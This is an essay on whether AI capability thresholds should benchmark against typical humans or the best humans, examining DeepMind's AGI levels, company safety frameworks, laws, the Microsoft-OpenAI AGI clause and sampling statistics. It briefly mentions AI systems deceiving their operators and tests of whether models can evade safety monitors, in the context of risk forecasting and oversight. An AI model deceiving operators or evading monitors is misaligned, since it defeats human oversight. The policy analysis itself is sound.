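# Typical humans or the human ceiling: which benchmark should AI capability thresholds use?

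## The two benchmarks and the question between them

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a company policy, a contract or a law requires someone to act. When the required action is a safeguard, such as more testing, tighter security or a pause in development, the threshold is a safety trigger. Many thresholds define the level by comparison with people, such as doing what a human can do or doing it better than an expert. The comparator is the person or group whose performance sets the level, and the choice of comparator can change that level greatly. For example, "better than humans" at chess could describe a program that plays badly but still better than the median adult, or one that plays better than every human who has ever lived.

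Two benchmarks lie at the ends of this range. A typical-human benchmark sets the threshold at the performance of the median person in a stated population. A human-ceiling benchmark sets it at the best performance any human has achieved, in one field or in every field.

Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, admits that drawing the line at the human level is arbitrary in one sense, since both the breadth of a system's abilities and its skill at each task vary continuously. He draws it there because of the consequences. A system with a narrower range than a person's remains a tool that makes its users more productive. A system that can do almost everything a person can do could act on its own, more like an additional worker, and could also do the research that produces better AI.

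The word "human" does little to specify a benchmark by itself. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google each define their goal in a way that could mean the best human at a task, a human picked at random, or an average over all humanity. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort the comparison allows. Proposals that do specify whom to compare AI with also differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) uses a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary schooling. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes furthest, concluding that people vary so much in education, culture and tools that "human-level" is only a sociological comparison and cannot define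 anything. That may be right about a theoretical definition, but a rule needs only a population, a set of tasks and a pass mark that two honest assessors would apply in the same way.

### Hassabis and Legg

The distinction between the typical person and the ceiling comes from a disagreement over the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), the usual label for a system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. On stage in May 2025, Kantrowitz asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, why he still thought the term important when others wanted to drop it (Kantrowitz 2025, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*). Hassabis replied that people were conflating two ideas. The first is what a typical person can do, which he suggested calling "typical human intelligence". He considered it an important milestone, economically and for products.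 The second, which he would call AGI, is what the human brain can do "as an architecture". To qualify, a system would have to show the range of things that the best humans in history, such as Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie, did with that one architecture, though not with one brain.

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who helped bring the term AGI into use, distinguishes the same two benchmarks and counts the lower one as AGI. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025), he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, and guessed that it was a few years off. He used "full AGI" for a system that can achieve the full spectrum of what human cognition makes possible, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. Beyond that is artificial superintelligence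 (ASI), which Legg said he had never managed to define without serious problems.

He also described a test for minimal AGI. Assessors assemble a large suite of tasks on which they know how people typically perform, and a system that fails any one of them fails the test. If it passes them all, a team spends a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot, and the team may look inside the system during the search. If the team finds no such task, Legg would say that for most practical purposes the system is a minimal AGI.

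### The case for each

Legg favors the lower bar because we already credit ordinary people with general intelligence. If the bar were much higher, we would be requiring machines to do things that many people can't. A definition of general intelligence that most people fail is flawed, because people are the examples we got the idea from.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, objected to an earlier version of this definition in 2023. He compared it to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. Nobody would buy a calculator because it beat the average human, since humans are bad at multiplying long numbers. Marcus also recalled that about eighteen months earlier he had offered a bet on AGI with five criteria, and that the field had generally found them reasonable even though ordinary untrained people could not meet two of them. When *Does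 AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) declared the evidence for human-level AI clear, Marcus again replied, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that the claim depended on redefining AGI.

The calculator example shows that we often want more from a machine than from a person. It does not show that a person who cannot multiply lacks general intelligence, so Legg's argument about the concept mostly still holds. Todd's complaint is more practical. He says that beating randomly selected humans is not very interesting because employers hire people who specialise in the job rather than people at random.

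Hassabis argues that the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, and that it is worth copying for the whole range of what it can do. A middling performance shows only part of that range. Legg grants much of this. He said that a system that does what is typical of human cognition does not show that its builders have found everything that extraordinary feats require. But the argument from the brain has a gap, because the record of what people have done gives only a lower bound on what a human brain could do. A human-ceiling benchmark has to use that record, since nobody can observe the capacity itself.

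In January 2026 Hassabis restated his view more strongly. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", and added the physical skill of elite athletes. Kantrowitz objected that such a system would be a superintelligence. Hassabis rejected this because individual humans, such as Einstein and Feynman, could do these things. He said superintelligence would mean going beyond that, for example by thinking in fourteen dimensions. The following month he said that the definition had never changed and proposed an "Einstein test" for it (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

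Whether this answer works depends on what "ceiling" means, and before that it helps to have the statistics in hand.

### Medians, percentiles and the "Levels of AGI"

Suppose 1,000 adults take a test and their scores follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve with most scores near the middle and fewer further out. The mean score is 50, and so is the median, the score that half the people fall below. The standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around the mean, is 10. A percentile gives the share of people below a score. A score of 60, one SD above the mean, is at about the 84th percentile, and a score of 70 is at about the 98th. Only one or two of the 1,000 people will score above 80.

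If an AI system scores 62, it beats about 88 per cent of the adults. But suppose only the 159 or so people who scored above 60 count as having the skill. Their median is about 64, and the system beats little more than a quarter of them. The same score is therefore well above the "typical human" when all the adults are counted, but below it when only the skilled ones are.

The best-known scale of AI ability uses the more demanding comparison group. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can handle.

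| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems given as examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
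| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

The original version of the paper called level 4 "Virtuoso", and a later revision renamed it. As of September 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1 for general ability, but already Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays.

The percentiles above level 1 refer to a sample of adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, for instance, the comparison is with people who are literate and fluent in English. Restricting the sample this way matters little for common skills but a great deal for rare ones. If one adult in a hundred can do a task at all, the median of those who can is at roughly the 99.5th percentile of all adults, and the median adult cannot do it. In a specialised field, a system could therefore meet a typical-human benchmark drawn from the whole population with almost no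 ability. Legg's definition avoids this problem by limiting the tasks to things people can typically do, while "Levels of AGI" limits the people instead, so the two produce different thresholds.

Google DeepMind's own researchers do not always distinguish the median human from the median skilled adult. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), again including Legg, place AGI at roughly the median individual performance of today's humans. They equate this with the Competent level of the 2023 ladder, which uses the median of skilled adults. They say they intend only a loose characterisation, but in a binding rule, confusing the two medians could decide whether a safeguard applies.

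### What "ceiling" and "typical" can mean

People use "the best humans" in at least three senses.

The *field ceiling* is the performance of the best person in one field, such as the strongest chess player or the best protein chemist. Machines have already passed some field ceilings. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, above the world's top scientists at that one task.

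A *universal genius* would be one person who is the best at everything, and no such person has ever existed. The idea matters only because people who speak loosely of a system "smarter than the smartest human" tend to imagine one, and a threshold based on a universal genius would not refer to any real person.

The *composite ceiling* requires a single system to match the best human performance in every field. This is what Hassabis means, as his remark about one architecture and many brains shows, and Legg's full AGI is nearly the same standard.

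His answer to the superintelligence objection now looks weaker. Some human has reached the mark in each field, but no one has come near the range of a system at the composite ceiling, which would match both Einstein in physics and Mozart in opera. Whether to call that superintelligence is a matter of taste, and opinions differ even within the one company. Genewein and colleagues reserve ASI for a far more capable system, one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. But they also allow that a system at merely expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. The composite ceiling falls somewhere between these two levels, in a range they chose not to divide.

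They fixed the technology of their imaginary experts at that of 2010 because better tools, schooling and textbooks make people more capable over time. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then using it. Any human benchmark, whether a ceiling or a median, therefore needs a date and a rule about tools.

"Typical" is ambiguous too. It can mean the *task median*, which requires the system to reach the median human score on every task. It can also mean a *middling person*, a real person whose abilities are ordinary overall but who may write a decent letter and be hopeless with maps. The task median is a much harder standard. If ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would reach the median on all ten. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the true share is larger, but it is still well below half.

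This is a problem for Legg. He argued for the lower bar because a definition should not exclude most people. But a system fails his test if it falls short of typical performance on any task in a suite that might run to thousands, and if "typical" means the median, almost every human would fail too. One solution is to count only tasks that nearly everyone can do. Another is to require most tasks rather than all, as both the 2023 ladder and *From AGI to ASI* do. Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, since individual people's abilities are uneven too, and they declined to name a figure.

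### From a definition to a trigger

Hassabis and Legg were both defining AGI, not proposing a safety trigger, and a good definition can make a bad trigger. A definition has to classify systems correctly, while a trigger has to make people act in time, which depends on what a system could do to the world and how long the safeguard takes to put in place. Legg said explicitly that minimal AGI marks a point in history and need not revolutionise anything, because the typical person is no Einstein. That is sensible as a definition, but it doesn't help a laboratory decide when to tighten its security. Hassabis's high standard for the word AGI also doesn't imply that safeguards can wait until a system meets it.

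Aguilera Briones also separates definitions of AGI from the thresholds that control deployment or contractual rights, and scores only the definitions against one another. Public statements can easily blur this distinction. OpenAI's president gave no definition or threshold when he announced "the AGI era" in September 2026, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted.

Using ability levels in governance requires an argument that connects a level of ability with a kind of harm. Morris and colleagues began one. They expected economic disruption and lost jobs at the Expert level, and thought that extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of a mistaken goal, would most likely appear at the Exceptional level and above. They judged that below Expert, the danger would come more from what people did with the systems. They also warned that the order in which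 a system gains its skills could matter, which a general percentile would not show. Their example of a bad order was strong chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

These were informed guesses, and the authors called for a fuller analysis of the risks at each level. They also pointed to a policy Anthropic had just published, which instead set its levels by the dangerous capabilities a system might have and tied containment measures to each level.

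## Which humans today's safety thresholds refer to

AI companies set most of the safety thresholds now in use for their own systems, in published policies that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company will apply when a system acquires them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares twelve such policies. Those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the most detailed about which people their thresholds refer to. None of the three companies sets a threshold at the median adult's performance, and only one of their thresholds, on OpenAI's list, appears to lie beyond the best human's.

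### A person helped or a person replaced

Thresholds can refer to humans in two ways. An uplift threshold concerns how much more a person can do with the system than without it, while a substitution threshold concerns whether the system can do a person's work instead of them. These require different abilities even when the person is the same. A system needs only a novice's skill to replace a laboratory novice, but it needs something closer to a trained specialist's knowledge to enable a novice to make a dangerous pathogen, because it has to supply most of what the novice lacks. A policy that refers to novices therefore doesn't necessarily set a low bar for the system.

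OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each risk. A system at the High level needs safeguards before release. A system at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a system is High if it gives "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a threat with tools and equipment but no human intervention.

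Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from July) sets almost the same lower threshold, which is significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. For novel weapons, a system crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the "small number" is in the hundreds, which makes such specialists rarer than one person in eight million, and the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. None of the three companies comes closer to a field ceiling in biology, but this threshold is still below the ceiling because the system only has to replace one of those specialists, not equal the best of them.

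The April 2026 edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, still the newest in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*), sets its threshold at help to "low to medium resourced actors". That phrase describes money and equipment. A professor with no funding and a rich beginner could both fit it, so nobody can place Google's comparator on a scale of ability.

Any human benchmark needs a fixed baseline, and all three companies set one, either by date or by a rule about tools. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with no AI models better than those of 2023. Google's baseline excludes generative AI. Without a fixed baseline, a company could compare each new model with the one before, find a small difference every time, and never reach the threshold.

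### Cyber thresholds without people

OpenAI's and Google's cybersecurity thresholds don't compare AI systems with humans. OpenAI rates a system High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It rates a system Critical if the system can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Google's threshold is enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its table.

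A threshold like this can still lead a company to act. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It tightened its security controls, began monitoring every agentic use of Astra for risky actions, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls. OpenAI did not have to decide which human hacker Astra resembled, but the threshold's description of the targets was vague, so it had to judge what counts as "many" systems and how well protected a "hardened" one must be.

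### Research engineers, teams and rates of progress

The thresholds on AI research vary most. OpenAI's High level is equivalent to giving each of its researchers a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Its Critical level requires either a "superhuman" research-scientist agent or an improvement as large as that from its o1 model to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

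Google has one threshold for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and a higher one for a model that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI. Anthropic sets its threshold at a system that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, or at a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which it defines as a doubling of the rate.

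Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling a year's improvement. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined factor of nine. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, which is an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times. On the same arithmetic, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would give a factor of about 59,000 if it lasted a full year. The two companies also use different baselines. OpenAI uses 2024, while Anthropic uses both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

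The table gives each comparator and, where possible, its place in the human distribution. The placements are rough, since the companies give no percentiles.

| Threshold | Comparator | Place in the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novice with a basic technical background, helped | Above the median adult in training, well below a specialist |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Expert, helped; or nobody, if the system works alone | Within a small trained group; or none |
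| Anthropic, known weapons | Person with, say, a science degree, helped | Above the median adult in training, well below a specialist |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | One of some hundreds of leading specialists, replaced | Rarer than one in eight million, just below the field ceiling |
| Google, biology and related weapons | Actor with low to medium resources, helped | Cannot be placed |
| OpenAI and Google, cyber | Nobody | None |
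| OpenAI, AI research, High | Strong mid-career research engineer, supplied to each researcher | Above the middle of a highly selected profession |
| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | "Superhuman" research scientist; or five times the 2024 pace | Apparently above the field ceiling; or none |
| Google, AI research, lower | Historical rate of progress | None |
| Google, AI research, higher | Any team of Google's AI researchers, replaced | A group, so off the scale for individuals |
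| Anthropic, AI research | Whole research staff, replaced; or double the rate of progress | A group; or none |

OpenAI does not define "superhuman" in this entry. In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues use the word to mean better than every human. A reader could also interpret OpenAI's wording more loosely, as better than an ordinary research scientist, which would make the threshold much lower.

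A whole research staff is also a strange benchmark, because its members are good at different things and it has managers and a division of labour. Replacing all of it requires more breadth than matching its best member, and perhaps less brilliance. Anthropic counts a system as a substitute only if it costs no more than about five times as much as the staff, and Google requires roughly comparable costs. A system that could do all the work at twenty times the staff's cost would meet neither condition, though a government might be willing to pay for it.

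The humans used for comparison also change between versions of a policy. In March 2025 Anthropic had a separate AI research threshold, set at the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and a weapons threshold that referred to moderately resourced state programmes. Neither is in the July 2026 table. The lowest human benchmark for AI research thus rose from a junior employee to the entire staff. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

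The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed in the first version of the policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Specifying the human comparator precisely is less useful when the required action depends on what competitors do.

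### What the law adds

GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, describes companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers there adopted the idea of a capability threshold but mostly let the companies choose which humans to compare AI with.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, comes closest to naming a human level. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. One route to such an incident is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A second is conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it. This comparison to a human identifies the type of conduct and doesn't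 set a level of skill. The statute does not define "expert-level", and it requires large developers to publish their own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 after amendments brought it close to California's law, also leaves companies to set their own thresholds. So does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code define their own "risk tiers" in terms of model capabilities, for risks that include weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to align the company's practices with the Californian law and the European code, has tiers for the same four risks. Two companies can therefore comply with the same rule even if one's thresholds refer to a science graduate and the other's to a poorly funded group of unstated skill.

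The EU's AI Act, on which the code is based, defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with other AI rather than with humans. A general-purpose model has them if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the field advances. That makes some sense for a duty to examine the newest models. It would be a poor safety trigger for a specific harm, because a model can fall behind the leaders and still be as dangerous as it was when it led.

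### Superintelligence in policy

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence use the highest human comparator. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This threshold is higher than even the composite ceiling. A system that only equalled Einstein in physics and Mozart in music, as Hassabis requires for AGI, would not significantly outperform them, so the prohibition as worded would not clearly cover it.

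US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the same word for a much lower level of capability in a bill they introduced in September 2025 to set up federal testing of advanced AI. They define artificial superintelligence partly as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, but they don't specify which humans. If the benchmark is typical people, a system somewhat like Legg's minimal AGI could meet that part of the definition.

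The White House has since dropped the comparison with humans. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026 that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. An executive order issued the same day as the accord told federal agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition. The accord's first deadlines, which Reuters reported in December, concern internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for internal controls. These duties apply to the company, which does not have to find that a model has reached any human level before it hires an auditor.

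A ban on superintelligence is also difficult because regulators have to stop a project before the superintelligence exists. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence would probably be fatal to humanity, drafted an international agreement in 2025 that would address this by prohibiting training runs above 10^24 operations, regardless of how well the resulting system performed.

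### Computation and loss in place of ability

Much of the law uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for ability. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Officials can apply these thresholds before anyone has tested the model, and without comparing it to humans.

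However, the relation between computation and ability keeps shifting. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). By that count, most of Anthropic's models for the year would fall below the American threshold. The Californian law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so exactly how many fall below it depends on what Anthropic included in its figure.

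The disclosure accompanied a dispute about a different stand-in. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. In reinforcement learning it then practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, with rewards for success. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. The data gave some reason for urgency, as Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

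Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He showed this with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. Faisal reports almost the same loss for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, between about 0.902 and 0.904, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, and scored only 137. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

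A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes the other two drawbacks, which concern how companies would respond. A developer could, at almost no cost, change its training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A cap on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour.

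He proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch index; direct tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors; and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The third resembles the rates of progress already in all three company frameworks. None of them needs a human comparator, which avoids arguments over which humans to use. But a regulator could learn very little about what harm a model could do from a limit of, say, 160 on the index unless someone had connected that score with a harm. Using a single score also assumes that one number can sum up a system's abilities, which is doubtful if those abilities are very uneven.

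### What experts wanted from thresholds

The largest body of expert opinion on these choices predates most of the documents above. It comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), conducted by GovAI and OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, 268 of them from OECD.AI's own network, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), but every question was optional and many people skipped some.

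Participants agreed most strongly that outside actors should be able to verify thresholds (average score 1.56), followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They disagreed most strongly that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43), and they did not want governments to do it alone either (−0.42). Current practice fits these preferences badly, because companies choose their own comparators and usually judge for themselves whether a model has reached them.

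The experts disagreed most about whether some thresholds should be defined by training compute (standard deviation 0.97). Participants from the private sector leaned slightly against using compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). The experts were almost as divided over whether capability thresholds should decide if development pauses. They widely agreed, though, that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

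The sample is not neutral, because fewer than half of those invited replied and most invitations went to people already engaged in AI policy. The researchers also acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are appropriate at all, which may have implied that they are. More importantly, none of the 98 statements concerned which humans a threshold should refer to. The closest was about basing capability thresholds on human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. The survey therefore strongly supports outside verification but does not address whether thresholds should refer to the typical human or the human ceiling.

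### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI clause

One threshold based on human performance had legal force for years in a commercial contract. When Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft's rights would cover only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

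That definition does not specify which humans, and "most" might refer to the number of occupations, the hours worked or the wages paid. The interpretation would also have had large financial consequences, because OpenAI's own board could have declared AGI and thereby ended its largest investor's claim on whatever the company built next.

One way the companies tried to fix this was to define AGI by profit. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that an agreement from the previous year tied AGI to systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about 100 billion dollars. Profit is easier to verify than general intelligence, but this definition was no longer tied to human ability, because a limited program with a huge market could qualify ahead of a far more capable one with no customers.

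In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI before anyone declared AGI, limits on training compute would apply.

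The panel addressed the conflict of interest but did not establish which humans to compare a system with, and the companies' announcement contained no definition for the panel to apply. If Legg and Hassabis had both served on it, they could have agreed on every test result and still voted differently. Legg might have voted yes because the system did what people can typically do, while Hassabis might have voted no because it had produced nothing like general relativity. Appointing more experts, or more independent ones, would not have settled that disagreement, because the contract did not specify what they were to decide.

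In April 2026 the companies removed the trigger. Under the revised terms, OpenAI's payments run through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, though it is no longer exclusive. Dates and a cap make sense in a commercial deal, where both sides mainly need to know who pays whom and for how long. They would not work for most safeguards, because a dangerous ability may arrive before the date or long after it.

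Five months later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the "AGI era" announcement that AGI Society criticised for lacking a definition or threshold. By then such a remark had no contractual effect. Under the 2019 terms, a formal finding by OpenAI's board that AGI had been achieved could have cut Microsoft off from later technology, and under the October 2025 terms it would have gone to the panel.

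OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI under its old contract, whereas a company that must halt development at a safety threshold usually stands to lose by admitting it has reached that threshold. If the human benchmark is vague, either company can choose the interpretation that suits it. A precise benchmark doesn't remove the incentive, but it gives outsiders grounds to object. For example, an auditor can check whether a system could replace a company's research staff for no more than five times the cost, and can challenge the company if its answer is wrong.

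## How the median and the maximum of human performance are measured

To tell whether an AI system has reached the level of a typical human or of the best one, an auditor needs a human baseline, meaning the scores of people who took the same test. A sample of a thousand people is enough to estimate the median quite precisely, but no affordable sample would be enough to find the maximum.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

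*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Legg, Morris and others, proposes a way to place an AI system in the distribution of human ability. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the others.

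Assessors first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, come in several formats, and range from easy for people to very hard. Developers should never have seen them, because a system trained on the answers may only be reproducing them. An independent third party audits the tasks and the results.

A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The researchers limit their representative sample to adults with upper secondary schooling because they want to know how well a system will do real work, which uses knowledge people usually learn at school. This probably puts the sample's median somewhat above that of all adults.

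Finally, the assessors calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

The researchers describe three possible profiles. A system that falls below the sample median in at least one of the ten faculties is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten should do well in many settings. The researchers conclude that a system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range.

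That conclusion is a little generous, because a system that beats 99 per cent of people in each of ten faculties does not necessarily beat 99 per cent of people in all ten at once. If the faculties were unrelated, almost one person in ten would outdo the system in at least one of them (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096). Correlations between human abilities lower that figure. Most people exceed the median in at least one ability, just as most fall below it in at least one, so most of the sample would still beat the second system at something.

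In a footnote, the researchers mention a stronger test that requires the sample maximum in every faculty. They note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Their chart nevertheless shows the best of the three systems above the sample maximum, while the text puts it at the 99th percentile. They also concede that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture everything humans can do, so they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from such a profile.

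In March 2026 all of this was still a plan, and the three profiles were hypothetical. There were few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Google DeepMind was working with academics to build held-out tests. The researchers warn that cognitive tests cannot replace trials of a system on the work it will do, because nobody has yet established how a weakness in one faculty affects that work. An auditor therefore cannot determine from a cognitive profile alone whether a system needs tighter security.

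### Sampling error in the middle and at the top

The protocol doesn't specify a sample size. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen people take a test with normally distributed scores. The standard error of their median, which is the typical distance between the sample's median and the population's, is 1/(2*f*√*n*), where *n* is the number of people and *f* is the height of the distribution at its median. For a normal distribution, *f* is 0.399 when scores are measured in standard deviations (SD), so the standard error is about 1.25/√*n*. With 1,000 people, that is 0.04 SD, or 0.6 points on the IQ scale, where one SD is 15 points.

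The top score in such a sample averages about 3.2 SD above the mean and varies from sample to sample by about 0.35 SD, nearly nine times as much as the median does. In nine samples out of ten, it would fall between 2.7 and 3.9 SD above the mean, or IQs of about 141 to 158. The maximum varies more because it is one person's score on one day, while many people score close to the median, so one unusually good or bad participant hardly moves it.

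| People tested | Standard error of the median (SD) | Average top score (SD above the mean) | Variation in the top score (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 3.2 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 3.9 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0013 | 4.9 | 0.25 |

Increasing a sample from 1,000 people to a million cuts the median's error by a factor of about 32 but reduces the variation in the top score by less than a third. A worse problem is that the top score keeps rising as the sample grows, so the best person in a sample is a poor stand-in for the best person alive. On average, 1/(*n* + 1) of the population would score higher than the best of *n* people drawn at random, whatever the distribution, provided that ties are rare. If 1,000 people were drawn from all of humanity, about 8 million living people would score higher than the best of them.

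The specialists that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to are rarer than one person in eight million, so a random sample of 1,000 people has less than one chance in 8,000 of including one.

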